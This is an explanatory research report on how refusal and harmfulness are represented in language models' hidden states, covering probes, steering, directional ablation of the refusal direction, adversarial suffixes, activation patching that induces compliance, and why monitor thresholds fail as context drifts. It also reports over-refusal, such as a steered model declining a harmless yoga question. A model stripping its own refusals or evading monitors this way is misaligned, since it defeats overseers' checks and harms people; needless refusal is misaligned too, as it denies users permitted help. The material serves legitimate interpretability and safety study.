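# How context length and token position change refusal and other safety-relevant representations in language models

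## What a language model's hidden states are and how researchers read them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. For each token (a word or a fragment of one), the model computes a long list of numbers at every layer. Researchers call these lists hidden states, or activations. They can use hidden states to recover a fair amount of what the model has computed about its input, apparently including whether a request is harmful and whether the model is going to refuse it. A hidden state can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions, and a property such as harmfulness often varies along one direction in that space. Safety monitors measure how far a hidden state lies along such a direction, and steering methods push hidden states along it to change what the model does.

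Researchers find most of these directions using short prompts that contain one question with nothing before it. People now hold conversations of many turns with these models and give them inputs of up to a million tokens. A direction found on short prompts may or may not still work forty turns into a conversation, and "still work" can mean several different things.

### One exchange through a transformer

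Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. When a user asks one of them, "How do I pick a lock?", software splits the question into tokens and places them in a chat template, a set of fixed marker tokens that separate user messages from model replies. The result is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*. The markers can differ even between models trained from the same base model. In many templates the last markers open the model's reply, and without them a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took their readings from the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, because the model formulates its response there.

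Each token starts out as a vector that the model looks up in a table. In small models the vector has hundreds of coordinates; in large ones it can have tens of thousands. Every layer then adds two things to it. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

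The running sum is called the residual stream. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In this report, a hidden state is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer.

The MLP, a small network inside each layer, handles every token on its own. Earlier text can therefore reach a token only through the other component, attention; *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives a formal version of this point. Attention works through several heads in parallel. Each head turns every token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including $i$ (multiply matching coordinates,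 then add up the products). The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\big)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\big(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\big)}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of coordinates in a query. For three tokens with scaled scores of 2 for "lock", 1 for "pick" and 0 for "How", the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the results, and another matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream. The weights always sum to one, so when one token's weight rises, the total weight on the others falls. The scores as written don't account for word order. Most current models add this information by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

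The sum in the denominator stops at $i$, so a token's representation cannot depend on later tokens. This restriction is called causal masking. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that, as a result, a token's representation never changes once the model has processed it, so software can store the keys and values at every layer and reuse them for later tokens.

Suppose the model does not immediately help with the lock, and the user adds, "It's my own front door." The hidden states for "lock" do not change. Only the new tokens can combine the two messages, by matching their queries against the stored keys and drawing in the stored values. The same is true at turn forty (a turn is one user message and the model's reply). If a harmfulness signal has drifted by then, the drift is in the hidden states of later tokens. A monitor that rescored the first message, with the text before it unchanged, would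 produce the same score as before.

### Probes, steering vectors and error rates

Researchers usually find a direction by difference-in-means. They run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the hidden state at the same layer and token position for each prompt, average the states within each set, and subtract one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction this way. Researchers can also train a classifier, such as a logistic regression, and use its weights as the direction. Neither method shows that the model has only one such direction. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that finding a direction that steers refusal leaves open whether other structures in the model also carry refusal.

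A linear probe scores a hidden state $h$ by its dot product with a direction $w$. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses three. Let $w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1. A harmful request with hidden state $(3, 2, 5)$ scores $1.8 + 1.6 + 0 = 3.4$. A harmless request with hidden state $(1, -1, 6)$ scores $0.6 - 0.8 + 0 = -0.2$. With a threshold of 2.5, the probe flags the harmful request and passes the harmless one. The third coordinate is the largest in both hidden states, but it doesn't affect the scores because its weight in $w$ is 0.

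Steering uses the same kind of vector to change a hidden state instead of reading it. Adding $4w$ to the harmless request's hidden state while the model is running changes it to $(3.4, 2.2, 6)$, with a score of 3.8. The arithmetic guarantees that the score rises by 4, but whether the model now refuses depends on what the later layers do with the altered vector, and one has to run the model to find out.

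A probe's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. For example, if four harmful requests score 5, 4, 3 and 1, and four harmless ones score 2, 0, −1 and −2, a threshold of 2.5 gives no false positives and a false negative rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces the false negative rate to 0% but raises the false positive rate to 25%.

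AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The eight scores form sixteen pairs of a harmful and a harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in all but one pair, where it scores 1 and the harmless request scores 2, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94.

Two cautions apply to nearly every AUROC in this literature. First, a high value can coexist with poor detection at a strict threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested probes against jailbreak prompts, which people write to get past a model's refusals. On Llama-3, a linear probe had a mean AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 42% of the jailbreaks at a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives. A looser threshold would catch more jailbreaks but add false alarms, and a service with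 a million harmless requests a day would already have ten thousand of them a day at 1%.

A probe's baseline can also be well above an AUROC of 0.5. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a difference-in-means probe for texts that break a written rule. With only ten labelled pairs of texts, it reached an AUROC of about 0.94. Random directions averaged 0.71 under the same procedure, because it uses some labelled results to choose the best of 17 layers.

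### Four ways a direction can be stable

A team that found a direction using short prompts may ask whether it is stable at turn forty of a conversation. Stability can mean four things. *Geometry* is whether a direction refitted on hidden states from turn forty points the same way as the original, measured by cosine similarity (1 means the same way, 0 means perpendicular). *Ranking* is whether the original direction still scores harmful requests above harmless ones. *Threshold* is whether the old cut-off still gives roughly the old error rates. *Causal effect* is whether steering, which pushes hidden states along the direction, still changes behaviour as it did on the short prompts. Geometry is the easiest to compute, but it doesn't establish any of the other three on its own. A monitor depends on ranking and threshold, and a steering method depends on causal effect.

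A probe's threshold can fail even when its direction and the ranking of its scores stay the same. Suppose forty turns of conversation add the same vector $c$ to every hidden state the probe reads. This changes each score by $w \cdot c$. If $w \cdot c$ is −3, the harmful requests from before now score 2, 1, 0 and −2, and the harmless ones score −1, −3, −4 and −5. The AUROC is still 15/16, and refitting the difference-in-means direction gives the same result because $c$ cancels in the subtraction. But every score is now below the threshold of 2.5, so the monitor misses every harmful request.

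Real probes fail in a similar but milder way when the kind of text changes. Sadhu and colleagues moved their probe between twenty regulatory domains, and its AUROC hardly fell, from 0.952 to 0.943. A threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median of 7% in another, but in the worst 5% of domain pairs the rate reached 26–31% or more. Tehabsim and colleagues set their linear probes to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the same probes flagged between 12% and 20%, depending on the model. Neither group varied the depth of a conversation. But if a change of subject or writing style can change a threshold's false positive rate this much, there is little reason to expect the rate to stay the same after forty turns of accumulated text.

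Cosine similarity can also be misleading on its own. For example, the harmful and harmless averages might differ by $(2, 0)$ on short prompts and by $(2, 3)$ at turn forty, because a second coordinate has begun to separate the two classes as well. The cosine similarity between the old and refitted directions is then only 0.55. But the old direction depends only on the first coordinate, which hasn't changed, so its ranking and threshold work as well as before, and anyone who relied on the cosine would discard a working probe. Cosine similarity can also hide a failing probe. If the gap shrinks from $(2, 0)$ to $(0.1, 0)$, the cosine is 1, but ordinary variation between prompts swamps the difference and the AUROC falls towards 0.5.

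The order in which a direction ranks true and false answers can reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction that separated true from false answers to general questions. After a role-play conversation about whether the model was conscious, false answers on that subject scored higher on this direction than true ones, though answers to general science questions mostly kept their order.

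Causal effect is the hardest of the four to infer from the others. A probe can use any direction along which the two classes' hidden states differ, but steering, which pushes hidden states along a direction, works only if later layers respond to the push. Probing and steering therefore favour different vectors. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous family of directions between the plain difference of means and a version that discounts directions in which hidden states vary widely within each class. Discounting this variation helps a probe because the variation blurs its scores, but it gives no comparable help to steering. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the plain difference of means than the best probing directions were.

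A direction that separates cases well can be poor at steering the model. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, steering with the direction that separated the cases best raised the behavioural score only from 0.13 to 0.16 and caused refusals and repetition, while another direction raised it to 0.53. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests that this happens because trained probes put weight on directions that predict the label but have little effect on later computation. Restricting the probes to high-effect directions improved their steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and made them only slightly worse at detection.

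Those three studies compare different directions at a single moment. Lampinen and colleagues tested one direction at different points in a conversation and found that pushing the model's hidden states the same way along it could have opposite effects, though not in every conversation they tried.

### Position, length and content

By turn forty of a conversation, the token that the probe reads is thousands of positions from the start, thousands of tokens come before it, and those tokens contain subject matter. In ordinary use, position and context length change together, since the token in position 8,000 has exactly 7,999 tokens before it. Separating them requires an artificial change, such as giving a short prompt higher position numbers without adding any text. Adding neutral filler increases both position and length without adding subject matter. Replacing the earlier text with different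 text of the same length changes only the content.

Position can also mean a token's role in the input, which can matter even when the length hardly changes. The probe that Sadhu and colleagues built reads the last token of a text that states a rule and then describes a case. When they reordered the text to end on the rule, the probe's AUROC fell from about 0.95 to 0.67. A longer conversation can accidentally have a similar effect if the probe reads a token with a different role from the one its makers intended.

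Less evidence separates the effect of length from that of content. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a probe threshold meant to fire on 10% of tokens fired on 11.3% in 600-token contexts, 3.8% in answers full of numbers and 12.7% in chat instructions. Content changed the rate more than length did, but 600 tokens is very short by current standards. Lampinen and colleagues made a more informative comparison using a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which they had asked another model to make ten pages long. With the story in the context, the true-or-false readings on its subject barely changed, whereas the role-play conversation about consciousness reversed the readings on its subject. A large amount of preceding text was therefore not enough to cause the reversal.

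## How the refusal direction is found and what one direction explains

Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from single instructions, which are far shorter than a ten-page story. They showed that a chat model largely stops refusing harmful requests when this one direction is removed from its hidden states, and that adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. Later researchers have reproduced both effects, but many dispute that it is the only refusal direction.

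### Choosing one vector from many candidates

The experiments covered 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for help with cheating in online exams, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. They computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer for each template token that follows the instruction. For template token $i$ and layer $l$, it is

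$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

where $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the hidden state on prompt $t$. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, so this gives 160 candidates. The template tokens are the same for every prompt. As Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, explain, reading them helps to keep the content of individual prompts out of the vector.

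Arditi and colleagues used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts to choose one candidate. Generating a full reply for every candidate would have been slow, so they looked only at the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply. Models tend to open refusals with the same few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If $P$ is the total probability of those tokens, the refusal metric is $\log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$, which is 0 when $P$ is 0.5 and about 4.6 when $P$ is 0.99. They chose the candidate whose removal lowered this metric most on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to raise the average metric above zero on harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on those prompts almost unchanged. The candidate also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a vector from the last layers might work merely by blocking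 the words that refusals start with.

In nine of the 13 models, the selected direction came from the last template token, but in both Llama-3 models it came from the marker that closes the user's message, four tokens earlier. The layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through the model (Llama-2 70B) to more than three quarters (Qwen 72B). There is therefore no standard token position or layer for reading refusal, and a team that moves to a new model has to search again.

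Siu and colleagues point out that judging refusal by a reply's opening words can misclassify it, since a reply beginning "I can do that!" would look like a refusal and one beginning "Here's why I cannot help" would not. Their method ignores the output and selects the candidate direction that, when added, makes the hidden states of harmless prompts most similar to those of harmful prompts, and that has the reverse effect when removed. This worked about as well as the original selection method in ordinary tests, and it still found usable directions in models that an adversary had caused to refuse everything. The refusal direction is therefore probably not an artefact of a few stock phrases.

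### Adding and removing the direction

Activation addition takes the chosen vector $r$ and adds it to the hidden state of every token, at the layer that $r$ came from:

$$x' = x + r$$

Directional ablation uses $\hat r$, the same vector scaled to length 1, and removes each hidden state's component along it, for every token at every layer:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x)$$

In the earlier probe example, the harmful request $(3, 2, 5)$ scored 3.4 along the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Ablating that direction subtracts $3.4 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and leaves $(0.96, -0.72, 5)$, whose component along the direction is zero. Every prompt ends up at zero, whether harmful or not. However, the usual value for a harmless prompt may not be zero. Siu and colleagues also tested affine concept editing, a variant that resets the component to the harmless average instead.

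Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction reduced refusals, and the models wrote content that a separate safety classifier marked as unsafe. Adding the direction increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined and warned that yoga could be dangerous.

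Other groups have reproduced the ablation result. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) ablated one direction in Llama-3.1-8B and cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found a similar drop in four models. It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" for what it does, and they allow that it might represent harm or danger instead. Later experiments separate harmfulness from refusal.

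### The conditions of the finding

Every prompt in these experiments was a single instruction in a chat template, with no earlier turns. Arditi and colleagues also drew harmful requests from HarmBench, but left out instructions that need accompanying context. They filtered the validation and test prompts by the refusal metric, dropping harmful prompts that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones it seemed likely to refuse. The replies were at most 512 tokens long.

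Arditi and colleagues set out to show that such a direction exists, not to test long contexts, so none of this is a flaw in their paper. But their results don't establish any of the four kinds of stability at turn forty. They took their averages at the first marker that closes a user's message, with one instruction before it, whereas a forty-turn conversation contains forty such markers.

One of their experiments shows what happens when extra text follows a request. They appended a single adversarial suffix, a string optimised to get past refusals, to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. This reduced the refusal direction in the last token's hidden state to about the level seen for harmless instructions. A random suffix of the same length had no such effect. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the instruction, but with the adversarial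 suffix their attention shifted to the suffix. At this scale, the amount of added text mattered much less than how strongly it drew attention. However, this was one suffix on one small model, and a suffix is far shorter than forty turns.

### The dispute over "single"

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of difference-in-means. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until it met three requirements: adding it caused refusals, ablating it stopped them, and ablating it on harmless prompts changed little else. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. For perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they defined a concept cone as

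$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two vectors, this is the quarter of a plane between them. The coefficients can't be negative because a negative one would reduce refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found such cones in every model they tested, with up to five dimensions. In higher-dimensional cones, more of the directions they sampled had little effect. This happened less in larger Qwen 2.5 models than in small ones. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reaches a similar view by a different method and describes refusal as a manifold (a curved region) instead of a line.

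Two refusal directions can be perpendicular without being separate mechanisms. Ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but can change it in later layers, which compute from the altered hidden state. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, under which ablating one direction must not change the hidden state's cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They found several directions that met it. Ablating more of these together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more stopped more than ablating the original difference-in-means direction.

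Wollschläger and colleagues trained the new directions to reproduce target outputs, which they had generated by adding or ablating the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept the gradient search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The experiments show that many vectors can produce the same effect, but they are weaker evidence about how many the model uses in practice.

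Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of eleven categories in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). The categories include hate speech, unqualified professional advice, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as a human being. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Part of the difference may come from subject matter, since hate-speech prompts share a topic as well as being prompts a model should refuse.

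When the researchers added the eleven directions to hidden states, however, the directions had almost the same effect. The test set had 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model got half of each right. With steering, Gemma refused 92–100% of the first group and 93–100% of the second, whichever direction was used. Overall accuracy stayed near 50% in all three models tested. Joad and colleagues call this a single control knob, because steering makes the model refuse more without making it better at telling which requests deserve refusal. The wording of the responses did change with the direction. One direction led the model to stress that it isn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion. The reported steering strengths were high enough to make the model refuse nearly everything, which would hide modest differences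 between directions. The direction for incomplete requests was also noticeably weaker than the rest on Llama and Qwen.

Ablation results were less uniform. On harmful prompts that the model normally refused, removing the direction for one category usually stopped few refusals. It stopped at most 14% on Gemma and 39% on Llama, and from 1% to 74% on Qwen. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all eleven categories stopped 81% on Gemma, 70% on Llama and 87% on Qwen. The low figures for some safety directions are hard to reconcile with the collapse in refusals that Arditi and colleagues reported, and with a separate test in which Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction and saw refusals in the safety categories collapse.

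The October 2026 study *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, by Wang, Miehling and colleagues, examines how many directions are enough to control a behaviour. A behaviour has steering dimensionality $t$ if control improves as the researcher uses more directions, up to $t$, and then levels off, both when adding the directions and when ablating them. For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and several different directions worked about equally well.

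Wang and colleagues then told the models to refuse every request, even a question about nuclear fission. Five dimensions did not reliably control this kind of refusal. Ablating them barely worked on Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent. The one-dimensional safety direction also did little to suppress these refusals. The researchers read safety refusal at the end of a prompt but general refusal at the end of a finished reply, so some of the difference between the two kinds of refusal may come from token position rather than the reason for refusing. Even so, the failure of the safety direction shows that a model can refuse in a way that this direction doesn't control.

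Mistaken refusals of safe requests also differ from justified ones. Maskey and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary tasks that contained alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The average direction for mistaken refusals varied by task and had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests at layer 17. Ablating the harmful-request direction reduced mistaken refusals less than it reduced justified ones, so it is a poor way to correct them.

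Coalson and Hong argue that extra refusal directions don't protect ordinary models, because removing one direction is still enough to disable refusal. To make models that resist this, they ran ten rounds of training. In each round, they found a refusal direction, ablated it together with all those from earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. In the resulting version of Llama-3 8B, adding any one of three directions cut compliance with harmless requests below 10%, and adding either of two others cut it below 80%. Ablating all ten raised the rate of harmful replies only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, trained with only the newest direction ablated in each round, ablating all ten raised the rate from 0% to 97%. The last five directions were hardly present in the hidden states for any kind of prompt, so "ten refusal directions" would overstate the result.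 Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in some nonlinear way that a search for directions can't detect.

### How one knob can have many directions

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because many directions can change a behaviour that varies in only one way. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two coordinates exceeds 1.5, and a harmful request has the hidden state $(1, 1)$. Refusal then depends only on the sum. Adding either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ raises the sum, although these vectors are perpendicular, and ablating either one lowers it to 1 and stops the refusal. Every direction between them also works, so there is a two-dimensional cone of directions that all control the same quantity.

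This example also accounts for the models that Coalson and Hong trained. If the threshold is 0.5 instead of 1.5, ablating one coordinate leaves a sum of 1, so the model still refuses unless both are ablated. An ordinary model can be like the 1.5 case, where there is more than one refusal direction and ablating any one of them stops refusal.

Joad and colleagues examined the eleven categories with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They found a small core of features that were active for many kinds of refusal, and many others that were each specific to one style or subject. Suppose the first coordinate represents the core, the second a moralising style and the third a confused style. The direction for moralising refusals is then $(1, 1, 0)$ and the direction for confused ones is $(1, 0, 1)$. Their cosine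 similarity is only 0.5, in the middle of the range Joad and colleagues measured, but adding either direction to a hidden state raises the core coordinate by 1.

Ablating the moralising direction from a confused refusal with the hidden state $(1, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$. Half of the core, the first coordinate, remains, so the model may still refuse. Ablating the average of the two directions, $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$, leaves $(0, -0.5, 0.5)$, which has no core component. This would explain why the mixed direction worked so much better than the individual ones. Real models are unlikely to be this tidy, but in a further test Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of just ten refusal features and got the same control over refusal, while random features had a much weaker effect.

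Some differences between vectors may not matter at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximation that adding a small vector $v$ at one layer changes the model's output by $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to the hidden state. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

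and the two vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, even if they point in quite different directions. Behaviour alone can't tell a researcher which of them the model "really" uses. Their experiments covered traits such as formality and politeness, not refusal. In the most striking case, two vectors for sentiment with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had nearly the same effect, though this could also happen if neither vector had much effect to begin with.

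### Where context can enter

If refusal depends on several components of the hidden state rather than one, context can affect it by changing any of them. In the example with a threshold of 1.5, suppose earlier role-play lowers the second coordinate, so that the same harmful request now has the hidden state $(1, 0.2)$. The coordinates sum to 1.2, which is below the threshold, so the model complies. A probe that reads only the first coordinate gives the request the same score as before and misses the change.

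Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found components that behave somewhat like this. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, fitted a linear map from its hidden states before training to those after, and split the change into perpendicular components. In later layers, the largest component predicted refusal well. Smaller components responded to how a request was framed. On an example prompt, one component in layer 14 responded mostly to the words "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and it tended to lower the main refusal component in layer 25. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and tended to raise the main refusal component.

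The smaller components also affected behaviour. When Pan and colleagues removed one of them, the model stopped refusing a family of jailbreaks that use imaginary scenarios, but it kept refusing other kinds. These components reflect what one round of training on jailbreaks added to the model, so they may not match the ones an ordinary chat model relies on.

Coalson and Hong found that the wording of a request can weaken some refusal directions more than others. In their specially trained Llama-3 8B, one type of jailbreak weakened each of the first five refusal directions by 10–15%. Two other types weakened the first two directions by 53–58% and the next three by 25–45%. All three types used the same harmful requests, so the difference came from the text around them.

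All of that text was inside a single prompt. But a later token can attend to a fictional frame in turn three much as it can to one in the current message, so a conversation could plausibly keep one of the smaller components active for many turns. None of these experiments measured how often that happens or how large the effect is.

Joad and colleagues found cosine similarities of about 0.5 between the directions for different kinds of refusal on short prompts, even though either direction controlled refusal in the same way. A value near 0.5 between the short-prompt direction and one refitted at turn forty of a conversation would therefore not show that the mechanism controlling refusal had changed.

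## Which tokens carry harmfulness and which carry refusal

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction using prompts where harm and refusal nearly always went together, so it might represent either. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts where the model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, and finds that what a hidden state represents depends on which token it belongs to.

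### The end of the message and the end of the template

Zhao and colleagues noticed that chat models may stop refusing a harmful instruction if the template tokens after it are missing. The instruction is unchanged, so some of the processing that leads to refusal probably happens at the template tokens. They therefore compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token before the reply. Both tokens can attend to the whole instruction.

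For each place, they took the hidden states of harmful instructions that the model refused and of harmless ones that it accepted, and treated these as two reference clusters. One of their measures for a new hidden state $h$ compares its cosine similarity with each cluster's centre, $\mu$:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

The model's mistakes help distinguish harmfulness from refusal. At the last instruction token, harmful instructions that the model had accepted were still closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless ones that it had refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last template token, the mistakes instead grouped by whether the model had accepted or refused. The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also covers neighbouring tokens, and only at the last instruction token did both kinds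 of mistake group by harmfulness in every model.

The template result could also be explained if the template tokens represent harmfulness too, and the model makes mistakes because it misjudges the harm. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless instructions made models refuse them, so measuring refusal rates alone was not enough to distinguish the directions.

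The researchers used a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce different words. They showed the model a user's request, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model answers "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed that answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. The model answers "Certainly" for a request to make a bomb, and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed that answer to "No".

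A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that "No" is an answer here, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly makes the model produce words it uses to refuse. The objection weakens the cake result, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word typical of refusals. The bomb result is better evidence, because a direction that made requests seem more harmful should have left that answer at "Certainly".

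Zhao and colleagues then built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by which cluster its hidden state falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time with Qwen2's hidden states, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Across jailbreak types, it did about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better. It also kept working after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, which changed the models' behaviour but barely affected the harmfulness signal. Latent Guard still misclassified a quarter of the persuasion jailbreaks, and its accuracy doesn't measure how well it would do at a strict threshold.

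The last instruction token can be a question mark, a full stop or any word, and this variation can affect measurements taken there. Template tokens avoid this problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token in 75 trained models. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained the scores along the direction. After the researchers subtracted the average score for each final token, the remaining scores still had a mean correlation of 0.74 between models trained in the same way, about the same as for refusal scores.

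### What the reply draws on

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how far refusal depends on the template tokens between the instruction and the reply. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same token length and tested six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Many attention heads at the last template token attended more to the template and less to the instruction on harmful inputs than on harmless ones. One head in Llama-3-8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless instruction, but to the template's "assistant" token when the instruction was harmful.

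Attention weights alone don't show what a decision depends on, so they also ran a causal test called activation patching. While the model processed a harmful request, they replaced some of the value vectors read by the last template token with those from the matching harmless request. They measured the shift towards compliance using a difference-in-means probe that was 98.7% accurate on unpatched prompts. Replacing the template's values in a few important heads had a large effect, much larger than replacing the instruction's values. In most models, a wide gap between the two remained however many heads they patched.

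The harmful instruction still matters, because the template tokens had already processed it by the time the last of them attended to the others, and their hidden states held a summary of it. The experiment indicates that whether the reply starts with a refusal depends mainly on that summary. Patching the template's values throughout a reply also made models comply with harmful requests about as often as established jailbreaks did, or more often.

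Leong and colleagues then trained probes at each template token of Llama-3-8B and ran them on jailbreaks. Successful jailbreaks lowered the share of hidden states that the probes classified as harmful at every template token. When a jailbreak failed, the share at the last few template tokens began low and rose sharply in the middle layers. They interpret the lower share under successful jailbreaks as a loss of information about harmfulness. But they trained the probes on harmful and harmless instructions, and a model usually refuses harmful instructions and accepts harmless ones. The probes could therefore be detecting refusal, and the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that they mostly are. In that case, a successful jailbreak would lower the share even if the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction were intact.

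### The first few tokens of the reply

The hidden state at the last template token produces the first token of the reply. Safety training that mainly changes how replies begin would therefore have much of its effect there, and in 2024 Qi, Panda and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that training at the time did mainly that. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They compared each chat model with its base model, the version before safety and chat training, one reply token at a time. For an instruction $x$ and a harmful reply $y$, they computed

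$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

This is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for token $k$, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. It was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. A refusal's opening words were also enough to prevent most harmful replies. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

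Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because human-written training examples rarely start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces the bad openings it would need to be penalised for. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that training methods usually penalise a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, which favours changing only a few tokens.

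*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes alignment of this kind as still common in current models, but also shows that different training can move the effect. Its models first assess a conversation, then commit to a decision, then reply. Versions with and without the safety training diverged throughout the assessment, and the divergence peaked near the decision token instead of at the first token. Where a safety signal is strongest therefore depends partly on training and can differ between models.

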